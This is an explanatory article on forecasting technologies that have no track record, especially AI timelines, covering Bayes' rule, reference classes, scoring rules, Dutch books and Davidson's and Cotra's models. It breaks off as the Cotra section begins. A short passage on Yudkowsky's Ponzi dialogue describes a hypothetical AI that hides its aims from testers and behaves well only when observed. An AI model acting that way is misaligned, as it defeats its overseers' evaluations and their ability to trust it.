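# Forecasting technologies with no track record: theory-based probabilities and the demand for direct evidence

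## What it means to forecast a technology that does not yet exist

Technological forecasting means estimating when a technology will arrive and what will follow from it. Most forecasts rely on a record of past cases. A car insurer setting a premium for a new customer, for example, looks up how often similar drivers have crashed. A technology that nobody has built has no such record, so forecasters have to rely on something else, such as a theory of how it would work, the trend in a related quantity, or a comparison with older inventions. People disagree about how much these forecasts are worth. The problem arose with flight and nuclear energy, and it is now most pressing with artificial intelligence (AI), where forecasters publish dates and probabilities for machines unlike any that exist.

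One such question is whether a machine that can replace human AI researchers will exist by the end of 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, says that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives at roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen during 2027, so long as nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Zvi Mowshowitz responded in a newsletter post, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), and put the chance below 50%, though not far below. Earlier that year, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, answered a similar question about a system that trains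 a more powerful successor with no human involved. He put the chance at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

None of these numbers is a count of past cases. No company has ever reached the point in question. That was also true in 1990, and it will still be true the day before the first company gets there, if one ever does. Every invention lacks past successes until it first appears, so their absence does very little to distinguish a machine that is one year away from one that is a century away or impossible. A forecaster can count something else, such as how often other long-awaited inventions arrived on schedule, but somebody has to decide which inventions to include.

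### Reference classes and degrees of precedent

A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups a new one. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, most competitive forecasters start with a reference class because counting real events helps counter the biases of storytelling. But any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one the forecaster uses. Philosophers usually raise this problem against frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some set of cases. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that rival interpretations, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, face versions of the same problem, so rejecting frequentism does not avoid it.

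The choice of reference class matters much more in some subjects than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), describe a spectrum. Past coin tosses are a highly reliable guide to future ones. An estimate of car accident risk might vary by something like 20% depending on the data set, which is good enough for an insurer. Geopolitical events are harder to estimate. As of 2015 no country had left the euro, and a Greek exit seemed to have no precedent. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom they quote, replied that it could be classed with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. Each of those classes contains past cases to count, but they may give different probabilities.

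A new kind of mind is the extreme case. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects the classes and analogies that people have proposed for AI more capable than humans, including the effects of human intelligence, corporations and present-day AI systems. Different ways of interpreting and combining them gave priors for human extinction from such AI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of more than 1,600. An insurer can live with 20%, but a range this wide is hard to use for anything except showing that the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of class.

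The estimate for a catastrophic asteroid impact is much firmer than the one for the currency union, even though it has less precedent. The currency union at least has similar cases to compare it with, while nobody has recorded an impact that caused a global catastrophe for human civilization. But astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can model how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises and extend that relationship to sizes that no one has seen strike. They can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an exception that works only because the system is purely physical. Even so, it shows that a forecast can be good without a direct precedent if the theory linking the observed cases to the unobserved one is good.

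Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, gives an everyday example in an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus. A pedestrian who sees a car coming can tell whether it will hit them by projecting a short chain of events forward, without asking how often cars hit people. De Neufville adds that this method quickly gets weaker the further ahead the forecaster looks, because the possible outcomes multiply and the forecaster may be missing something. He recommends comparison with similar but more routine events wherever any exist. Nuclear war would differ from conventional war, for instance, but the two probably escalate in similar ways.

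Some writers think that a spectrum understates the gap. The essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* holds that the probability of a bridge collapsing and a personal 15% for AI killing everyone differ in structure, even though people write both as percentages. This view has some merit, since an engineer can defend the bridge figure with shared data and the 15% may have nothing comparable behind it. But the asteroid estimate relies partly on counts and partly on theory, so it is difficult to separate probabilities cleanly into two types.

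### Bayes' rule

When a forecaster has some starting probability and then learns something new, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The starting probability is the prior. It is easiest to handle as odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1:4. The new information enters through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

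posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the initial odds of 1:4 by 3 gives 3:4, which is a probability of 3/(3+4), or about 43%. The positive result roughly doubles the probability that the patient is sick, from 20%, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy.

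The prior matters as much as the test. If the disease had been rarer, with one sick patient for every 99 healthy ones, the same positive result would have given odds of 3:99, or about 3%. Further evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. A second positive result with a ratio of 3 would raise them from 3:4 to 9:4, or 69%, but only if the second test's errors were independent of the first's. Two laboratories that analyze the same contaminated sample can both be wrong for the same reason, so their results should count as one test. Evidence that is equally probable whether or not the patient is sick has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however striking it looks.

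In medicine, all of these inputs can come from counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives another example, using American deaths in the year 2000. A randomly chosen American had a 0.87% probability of dying that year. Learning that the person was 75 or older carries a likelihood ratio of about 10 and raises the probability to 8.2%, which is exactly the death rate found by counting deaths in that age group. The encyclopedia also notes that people with different priors can often agree on the likelihoods, for example if they know how often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true. They then disagree only about the priors. Forecasters of an unbuilt technology seldom agree even that much, because both the prior and the likelihood ratio are matters of judgment.

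Direct evidence consists of observations of the forecast event itself, or of cases similar enough to count alongside it. Indirect evidence bears on the event only through a theory or model. The forecasts for 2027 rest on indirect evidence, and the largest single piece of it was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Nobody at METR saw a machine that could replace the company's researchers, and forecasting when one might arrive from the doubled pace requires a model that connects the two.

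To apply Bayes' rule to the report, a forecaster would have to estimate how much more probable a doubling in late 2026 is if the machine arrives in 2027 than if it arrives later or never. That number can't be looked up. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given a probability below 4% to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November, which they took the report to imply. An observation that unlikely under the model can be strong evidence for an earlier date, but it is also evidence against the model, and they looked for what was wrong with it.

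Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other readers could not inspect it. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites a skeptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was alarmed by the findings, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

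### Grading forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about seven in ten of the things given 70% come true. But someone who gives every day of the year the average chance of rain is also well calibrated, and their forecasts are of little use. Scoring rules reward forecasts that are both calibrated and informative. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 43% scores 0.32 if the event happens and 0.18 if it does not, and a lower average over many forecasts is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The same forecast scores −0.84 if the event happens and −0.56 if it does not, and scores nearer to zero are better. Under both rules, forecasters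 do best on average by reporting what they believe. The rules differ most at the extremes. If an event given a probability of zero happens, the forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and no number of good forecasts afterwards can raise the average.

Scores of this kind are much less informative about forecasts of rare events than about forecasts of everyday ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, on questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. A judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of seeing the truthful forecaster score better. No person could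 therefore build up a track record long enough to reveal a habit of inflating one-in-a-million risks to one in a hundred.

That problem barely affects a question such as whether the machine will arrive by the end of 2027, for which the published probabilities are in the middle of the range. The difficulty with this question is that it resolves only once. If one forecaster says 30% and another says 60%, the machine's arrival would favor the second by a likelihood ratio of 2, and its failure to arrive by then would favor the first by 70/40, or 1.75. Either result is weaker evidence about who forecasts better than the medical test was about who is sick.

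One can look instead at how the same people did on other questions. Superforecasters, people whose forecasts have been measured as unusually accurate, earned their record mostly on short-run political and economic questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on these traditional questions, but nobody yet knows how quickly the skill fades as questions become less traditional, so it is unclear whether a good record on elections carries over to inventions.

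### Two approaches

One response is to start from a theory-based prior, a probability that comes from a model of how something works or develops, and update it by Bayes' rule on all relevant evidence, direct or indirect. This approach is based on subjective Bayesianism, which holds that probabilities are degrees of belief that should obey the probability rules and change with evidence in this way. A forecaster with little evidence can still make a forecast, but it will spread over a wide range of possible dates.

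The opposite response, radical empiricism, gives a forecast weight only to the extent that it rests on observed cases or on a method whose accuracy has been measured. Even an ingenious model of how AI will develop gets no weight until it, or the method behind it, has predicted things that people could check. Without observed cases or a tested method, a radical empiricist does not treat anyone's forecast as information about the world.

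"Radical empiricism" is a label for one end of a range, and few people use it for their own view. (William James, who made the phrase known in philosophy, meant something else by it: that the relations between things are as much a part of experience as the things themselves.) Most people in the dispute hold views somewhere between the two ends. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, accept the asteroid estimate, including the theory it relies on. De Neufville is willing to forecast events without precedent but thinks any realistic forecast of them should be highly uncertain. The two approaches also agree about coins and car accidents, where a Bayesian with plenty of data ends up close to the observed frequency, but they diverge as relevant cases become scarce.

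### Arrival, effects and action

Arguments about a coming technology often mix up three questions: when it will arrive, what it will do, and what anyone should do about it. Mowshowitz separates several dates that people lump together as AI "timelines", including when a system with some capability exists, when it has some effect on the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Evidence that helps answer one question may be nearly useless for another. METR's finding that research has sped up is evidence about when automated researchers will arrive, but has little bearing on whether they would be dangerous. Freitas Groff's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for AI causing extinction by 2070 combines arrival with effects, since AI must both exist by then and do the damage. Someone could give a low figure because they expect the technology late or because they expect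 it to be harmless, and a reader could not tell which from the number alone.

Deciding what to do depends on values and the consequences of acting, as well as on probabilities. A reader could accept every probability in Lifland and colleagues' post and still reject the industry-wide pause it calls for as too harmful, or give the probabilities no weight and still want some easy precautions. The decision can also affect the forecast. Lifland and colleagues made their prediction for 2027 on the assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies paused as the post recommends, the machine might well not arrive in 2027, and the forecast could not be graded.

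## The case for probabilities based on theory

Anyone who forecasts from theory needs a reason to express the result as a probability, since an engineer could describe how a machine might work without giving one. The classic defense of assigning probabilities comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in *La prévision* (1937). Both treated a degree of belief as the price a person considers right for a bet. In an example from Hájek, someone who is 50% confident that a coin will land heads regards 50 cents as the right price for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. A Dutch book is a combination of bets, each at a price the person accepts, that together lose that person money whatever happens.

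The simplest example of a guaranteed betting loss appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. A person who gives 51% to a claim and 51% to its denial would pay $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1. The same fault is harder to spot in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a machine a 30% chance of first appearing in the 2030s and a 20% chance of first appearing in the 2040s, but gives 60% to the two decades together. A bookmaker sells the forecaster a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the machine first appears in either decade. The bookmaker also buys a separate $1 ticket on each decade from the forecaster, for 30 cents and 20 cents. The forecaster loses 10 cents whether or not the machine first appears in either decade.

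| Machine first appears | Forecaster collects | Forecaster pays | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 2030s | $1 on the joint ticket | $1 on the 2030s ticket | −10 cents |
| In the 2040s | $1 on the joint ticket | $1 on the 2040s ticket | −10 cents |
| In neither decade | Nothing | Nothing | −10 cents |

If prices obey the probability rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved this in 1955.

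The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers the obvious objections to this argument. The forecaster can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. A generous bookmaker could even reverse every bet and hand the forecaster a sure profit. For these reasons, many philosophers now treat the lost 10 cents as an illustration of a deeper fault, a reading they trace to Ramsey. The joint ticket and the pair of separate tickets pay the same amount in every case, yet the forecaster values one at 60 cents and the other at 50. That is a kind of inconsistency whether or not anyone exploits it. Even this version of the argument assumes that the values of separate bets add up and that beliefs guide choices in the way the prices suggest.

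A similar argument applies to changes of belief. In the medical test described earlier, Bayes' rule raises a patient's probability of being sick from 20% to 43% after a positive result. A patient who planned to raise it only to 25% would accept a series of bets, most of them before the result and one after it, that together lose 7.5 cents on a $1 stake whatever the result. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker can rely on this loss only if the patient has settled on the faulty rule in advance. The argument therefore counts against bad plans for updating, but not against every unplanned change of mind.

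The Dutch book argument supports using the probability rules, but it doesn't favor one prior over another, so a forecaster has to get the prior from somewhere else. The forecaster above could repair the numbers by cutting the joint figure to 50%, by raising the separate ones, or by replacing all three with 1%, 1% and 2%. All of these repairs are coherent, and so is giving every untested technology a one-in-a-billion chance. People with such different priors may keep disagreeing until the technology arrives, even if they see the same evidence.

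### Decisions without a stated probability

People who distrust all these numbers might prefer not to give one, but they still have to act. In an exchange published partly as *Probabilities Without Measurements*, one participant observes that whether a person packs an umbrella depends on how confident they are that it will rain and how much they mind getting wet. If decisions always depend on such confidence, it makes sense to improve it, using counts of past cases where they exist, because there is no substitute for it.

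The implied probability is sometimes easy to work out. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a precaution that would prevent $100 billion of damage if a certain technology arrives within ten years. If it cares only about the average outcome in money, it should pay whenever the chance of arrival is above 1%. A government that refuses because nobody can know the probability is acting as if the chance were below 1%. We can infer only this upper limit from the refusal, and only if the government values the damage at $100 billion, since a government indifferent to the damage would also refuse.

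Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues that percentages can express differences that phrases like "very unlikely" cannot. That phrase fits both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy, but the second would require overturning known physics. Alexander also answers the complaint that giving a number implies knowledge the forecaster lacks. The right probability of heads is 50% for a coin known to be fair, for a coin with a bias in an unknown direction, and for some unidentified process whose two outcomes a stranger has labeled heads and tails. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about a Mars landing, but thinks that a probability is still the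 best way to state a lightly held opinion.

This argument supports stating a probability once somebody has one, but it is less clear that people should always start by producing one. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* imagines a person at a poker table who does not know the rules, the contents of the deck, or even what a card game is. That person would do better to ask questions than to put percentages on a muddled list of possibilities. Dutch book arguments concern ideal reasoners who already know every possibility, and forecasters of a new technology may be closer to the confused player. A critic in the umbrella exchange goes further, saying in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* that people can decide without any probabilities, by inventing options and looking for what is wrong with each.

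An observer could still work out what probability would justify the option that survives this criticism, but that would not show that the decision-maker would have chosen better by starting with a number. Whether explicit numbers help has to be judged by results, and some results exist. The short post *Why empiricists should believe in AI risk* describes what it calls the "Empiricist's Paradox". Superforecasters regularly reason about events for which they have no direct data, and the events they call 2% likely happen roughly 2% of the time, or slightly more. Someone who trusts measured accuracy should therefore prefer their numbers to an automatic zero. Before ChatGPT was released, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing one person in ten by 2100. The argument has some force, since zero is also a forecast and a reckless one. But superforecasters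 earned their record mainly on short-run questions, so that record supports choosing 2% over 0% much more strongly for a coup next year than for a new kind of machine this century.

### Why extrapolation needs a theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) that even the simplest extrapolation from a record depends on a theory. This challenges a radical empiricist who might say that a forecaster should at least stay close to the record and add as little theory as possible. Yudkowsky's dialogue concerns an investment firm called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated, run by Bernie Bankman, whose past investors all got back 144% of their money after two years. (A Ponzi scheme pays its early investors with the deposits of later ones.) The firm's Spokesperson insists that the empirical prediction is another 144% for the next investors, and that only elaborate speculation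 about Bankman's hidden motives could suggest anything else.

A character called the Epistemologist replies that two explanations fit the payments. Bankman may be earning an honest 20% a year, which compounds to 44% over two years, or he may be paying old investors promptly with new investors' money so that more people will invest. Nobody has observed whether he is honest, or the link between past payments and future ones. Anyone who predicts future payments from past ones must therefore have some view of what produces them.

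Bayes' rule shows how strongly the payments count as evidence. Suppose Ponzi schemes outnumber funds that can really earn 20% every year by ten to one. If both kinds would certainly have paid everyone so far, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at ten to one against Bankman. In practice the payments would be some evidence for him, because schemes sometimes collapse early. The Epistemologist mentions a 50% chance of collapse within two years as a reasonable guess. If that is right, two more years of prompt payment are twice as probable from an honest fund, and the odds against Bankman fall to five to one. After eight years they would favor him slightly. So a long record can be good evidence, but to judge how long is long enough, an investor has to know how often such schemes fail, and the record of payments doesn't include that information.

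A third character, the Scientist, still feels that simple continuation is more empirical. The Epistemologist asks whether Bankman will then go on paying 20% a year until the end of the universe. The Scientist says no, since the payments would hardly survive a nuclear war, and suggests extending observations only to similar conditions. But somebody has to decide which conditions are similar. Every measurement of the electron's mass made before 2025 shared the condition of predating 2025, yet no sensible physicist concluded that the mass might change that January. Yudkowsky accepts that continuation is the best forecast where nothing else is known to bear on the question, as with the electron. It is a mistake to treat a fund the same way, or a turkey that is fed every day until just before Thanksgiving. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for unbroken runs, puts the chance of another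 success after n successes at (n+1)/(n+2). After 300 days of meals, it would give the turkey a 99.7% chance of another one. The formula assumes that the chance is the same every day, which is false for a turkey the farmer plans to kill for Thanksgiving.

Yudkowsky's real target is the argument that future AI systems will behave well because present ones mostly do. A system clever enough to hide its aims from its testers would also behave well in tests. Good behavior by systems unable to deceive anyone is therefore weak evidence of how more deceptively capable systems would behave.

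Several readers objected that the Spokesperson is no empiricist, because a good empiricist would look at more than one firm's payments. Most investments earn far less than 20% a year, and people who offered extraordinary returns in the past usually turned out to be frauds. Counting those cases gives the right answer about Bankman without any theory of his motives. Other readers replied that counting this way already involves a theoretical choice, because it groups Bankman's offer with similar offers from other people rather than with his own earlier payments. Yudkowsky would let a count settle a question only when there is a single defensible reference class and the new case is as similar to its members as they are to one another, as when someone estimates when they will finish this year's holiday shopping.

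The reply about reference classes is correct, but it doesn't make theory-based forecasts any more accurate. Choosing the class of extraordinary offers takes a little theory, which an auditor could easily check by seeing whether funds with implausibly steady returns collapsed more often than others. A detailed account of how a future machine will behave takes a lot of theory, and people can check only parts of it. A radical empiricist can accept that both sides need some theory and still ask how well each theory has done when tested. By Yudkowsky's own two conditions, no reference class for advanced AI is good enough to settle the matter, so theory-based forecasts have one less alternative to compete with.

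Serious writers who argue as the Spokesperson does are also hard to find. One reader looked for an example in 2024 and found none. Another suggested *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Barnett and colleagues, but that paper takes the opposing theory seriously enough to test it. It argues that if AI systems had alien drives beneath a helpful surface, their misbehavior should look alien, whereas most observed misbehavior looks human. Critics dispute both the prediction and the description of the evidence. The two sides therefore disagree about which theory fits the evidence better, which is the kind of argument Yudkowsky's dialogue recommends.

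### The weight of empty years

A forecaster can also use a theory to interpret a long wait. Suppose someone gives a technology a 50% chance of being possible and thinks that, if it is possible, it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 50 years. The chance that it arrives in the first ten years is then 50% × 10/50, or 10%. If it hasn't arrived after twenty years, the chance that it is possible falls to 37.5%, but the chance that it arrives in the following ten years rises to 12.5%.

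A forecaster gives a technology a 50% chance of being possible and, if it is possible, an equal chance of arriving in each of the next 50 years. After 20 years, it has not arrived. This outcome was certain if the technology is impossible and had a probability of 30/50, or 0.6, if it is possible. The odds that it is possible therefore fall from 1:1 to 0.6:1, which lowers the probability from 50% to 37.5%. But if it is possible, it must now arrive in one of the remaining 30 years, so the chance that it arrives in the next ten is 37.5% × 10/30, or 12.5%, up from 10% at the start.

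| Empty years so far | Probability that it is possible | Chance of arrival in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| 20 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 30 | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 40 | 16.7% | 16.7% |

A forecaster can thus steadily come to think something is less likely to ever happen but more likely to happen soon. Similarly, when someone searches a desk for lost keys, each empty drawer raises both the probability that the keys are not in the desk and the probability that they are in the next drawer.

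The rise in the last column comes entirely from the assumption about timing. Suppose instead that the technology, if possible, has a constant 2% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, with no final date. Twenty empty years then lower the probability that it is possible to 40%, and the chance of arrival in the next ten years falls from 9.1% to 7.3%. Both versions determine how much the empty years change the ten-year forecast, but the forecast rises in the first and falls in the second. Anyone who says that decades of failure make success in the next decade less likely, or that the technology must be due by now, is therefore relying on a theory of when technologies arrive.

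### Expecting to change one's mind

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that when a more capable AI model comes out, many people who had not been worried about AI become worried. That makes sense if the model surprised them. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he argues that it makes much less sense if they had expected such progress all along, because someone who expects, on average, to be more worried later should be more worried now.

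The underlying rule is the martingale condition: today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. For a hypothesis H and the various pieces of evidence E that might come in,

P(H) = Σ P(E) × P(H | E)

where the sum covers every possible E. Carlsmith's example concerns GPT-6, which was then a distant prospect. Someone is 80% sure that it will be frighteningly capable. If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%. If they say 10% today because the danger feels remote, their numbers do not fit together. Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that AI of the relevant kind would exist by then at 65%. Together those figures imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the machines are built. Carlsmith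 realized that he would be far more frightened than that if he were actually facing them, and soon more than doubled the estimate.

The condition still lets people predict the direction of a change. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election expects to be 100% sure after reading tomorrow's newspaper. The small chance of a fall to zero balances the large chance of a small rise. A low probability can also be likely to rise for a while. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. A sign will appear a mile downstream only if there is no waterfall. Most likely no sign will appear and the risk will rise to 10%, but if one does appear, the risk will drop to zero.

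The condition does limit the chance of a large rise. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. This is a severe restriction for very small probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of it ever reaching 0.2%. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping below 99%.

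This creates a problem for people who plan to dismiss a risk until better evidence appears. Carlsmith considers someone who says the danger is below one in a thousand until the case for it passes conventional peer review. If they see a 10% chance that a paper in a journal such as *Nature* will make the case within ten years, and would then raise their estimate above 1%, they are already committed to a probability above one in a thousand. They can still ask for direct evidence before changing their mind, but their current estimate has to reflect the chance that such evidence will appear and persuade them.

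They could also restore consistency by deciding that the paper should not persuade them. A passenger who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem far more likely once the plane is in the air, but has no reason to worry more today. Under van Fraassen's Reflection principle, a person should adopt whatever probability they learn they will hold later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two well-known exceptions. Someone who ate spaghetti last night is nearly certain of it now, and should remain so even though in a year they will have forgotten and will give it a probability of 10%. Someone who has just taken a drug that will make them believe they can fly should not believe it now.

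Future beliefs therefore deserve trust only when they will come from learning something. It isn't always obvious in advance whether a frightening demonstration of a new AI system will inform people or only alarm them. Carlsmith calls this a judgment call and mostly sides with the later self, who will have seen more. He also warns against using this condition to defend an old estimate. A person whose estimate jumps from 0.1% to 10% may have received strong evidence or may have been wrong before. If they were wrong before, they should keep the new estimate, even though the old one implied that such a jump was almost impossible.

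## How theory-based forecasts of AI's arrival are calculated

Between 2020 and 2023, several researchers published forecasts of advanced AI that set out every step of the calculation. Tom Davidson treated each year of research as a trial that might succeed. Ajeya Cotra compared the computation that an advanced system might need with the amount a developer could afford. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten things that would have to happen and multiplied their probabilities. Newer forecasts have replaced all of their dates, but these three still show how people turn a theory into a number and how much those numbers can differ.

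### Years of research as trials

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what probability a hypothetical person in isolation should give to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The person has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that usually counts as the start of AI research, and has heard only how much effort researchers were making and that nobody had yet succeeded.

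The calculation starts from Laplace's rule of succession, the formula used to calculate the turkey's 99.7% chance of another meal. Laplace assumed that the chance of success stays the same from trial to trial and that, before the first trial, all its possible values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then 1/(n+2). This equals the share of successes the forecaster would have seen if one success and one failure had come before the real trials. With each year counted as a trial, 64 years without AGI give a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and about a 20% chance in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

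Davidson thought this was much too high. Before any trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first one, so under it the researchers at Dartmouth should have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. The answer also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance of success in the first ten years is 99% if each trial lasts a month and 83% if each lasts two years.

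His solution was to replace the 50% with a more sensible first-trial probability, f. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial becomes

1 / (1/f + n)

which is Laplace's rule again when f is 1/2. To find the chance of success at some point in the next m trials, it is easiest to work out the chance that they all fail. Write N for 1/f. The next trial fails with probability (N+n−1)/(N+n), the one after that with probability (N+n)/(N+n+1), and so on. When we multiply these fractions, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (N+n−1)/(N+n+m−1). Subtracting that from 1 gives

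chance of success within m more trials = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

*Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) is a guide to the model from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It counts 65 failed years by 2021, which leaves 15 years to the end of 2036. If f is 1/300, the chance of AGI in that time is 15/(300 + 65 + 15 − 1) = 15/379, or about 4%. Davidson started the forecast a year earlier, with 64 failed years and 16 years to go, and got 4.2%.

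That figure is low mostly because f is low, and the decades of failure contribute very little. With the same f and no failures, the chance of success in 16 years would be 16/315, or 5.1%, so 64 years of failure lowered it by less than one percentage point. If f were Laplace's 50%, the same failures would have lowered the chance from 94% to 20%. When f is 1/300, there is an even chance of success within the first 299 years, so the absence of AGI by 2020 is unsurprising. Anyone who wanted a figure far below 4% would have to believe that AGI would probably have taken many centuries even from the start.

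| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 0.52% |

*These are Davidson's figures, for a start in 1956 and no AGI by the end of 2020.*

The forecast depends mainly on f, which Davidson chose by looking at four reference classes. He gave the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because that list leaves out failures, he lowered the estimate to a 25% chance of success within a century, or an f of about 1/300. A second class, inventions that transformed work and society, suggested an f below 1/130, assuming there have been two such inventions. Davidson also checked that the method would not predict an absurd number of breakthroughs if applied to every technology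 that scientists were trying to build in 2020. This suggested an upper limit for f of 1/100 or 1/300, depending on how many breakthroughs would count as absurd.

The fourth class, notable mathematical conjectures, had the best data. One study found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. But Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI, and considered this the least informative of the four classes. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for f, and said that none of the arguments for it was strong.

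### From 4% to 8%

A year in which many people work on AI with fast computers is probably worth more than a year in which a few people work with slow ones. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system so far.

Both definitions raise the forecast because these quantities were growing quickly. Suppose one of them had doubled ten times between 1956 and 2020 and would double five more times by 2036. Each doubling contains about 70 increases of 1%, so the next 16 years would include half as many trials as the whole history of the field. If each calendar year were a trial, they would include only a quarter as many. With Davidson's central inputs, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' time and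 15% when he counted computation.

Davidson then combined the three ways of counting, giving each an initial weight of 30% and assigning the other 10% to the possibility that nobody can build AGI. With those weights, the average of 4%, 8%, 15% and zero is 8.1%. The full calculation also gave some weight to a start in 2000, roughly when a brain's worth of computing power first became affordable, and moved weight toward the versions in which the failure to build AGI to date was less surprising. It produced a probability of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Davidson set the weights by intuition, and other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18% by 2036.

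The assumption that each trial has the same chance of success is unrealistic, but it may matter less than it seems. Davidson also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These gave a much lower chance of success in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simpler model's, because the multi-step models contain no information about how many steps remain.

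A more serious limitation is that the person in isolation never hears what AI systems can do. Davidson left this out on purpose because he wanted a prior that people could update on evidence about AI capabilities. The omission makes the 8% a poor final forecast for anyone who had been following the field, even in 2021.

### Computation as the measure of progress

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses much more information about the technology. Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. The calculation has four main inputs: the computation needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that amount, the price of computation, and the most a developer would spend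 on it. Together they give the first year in which somebody could afford the training, though building the system might take longer.

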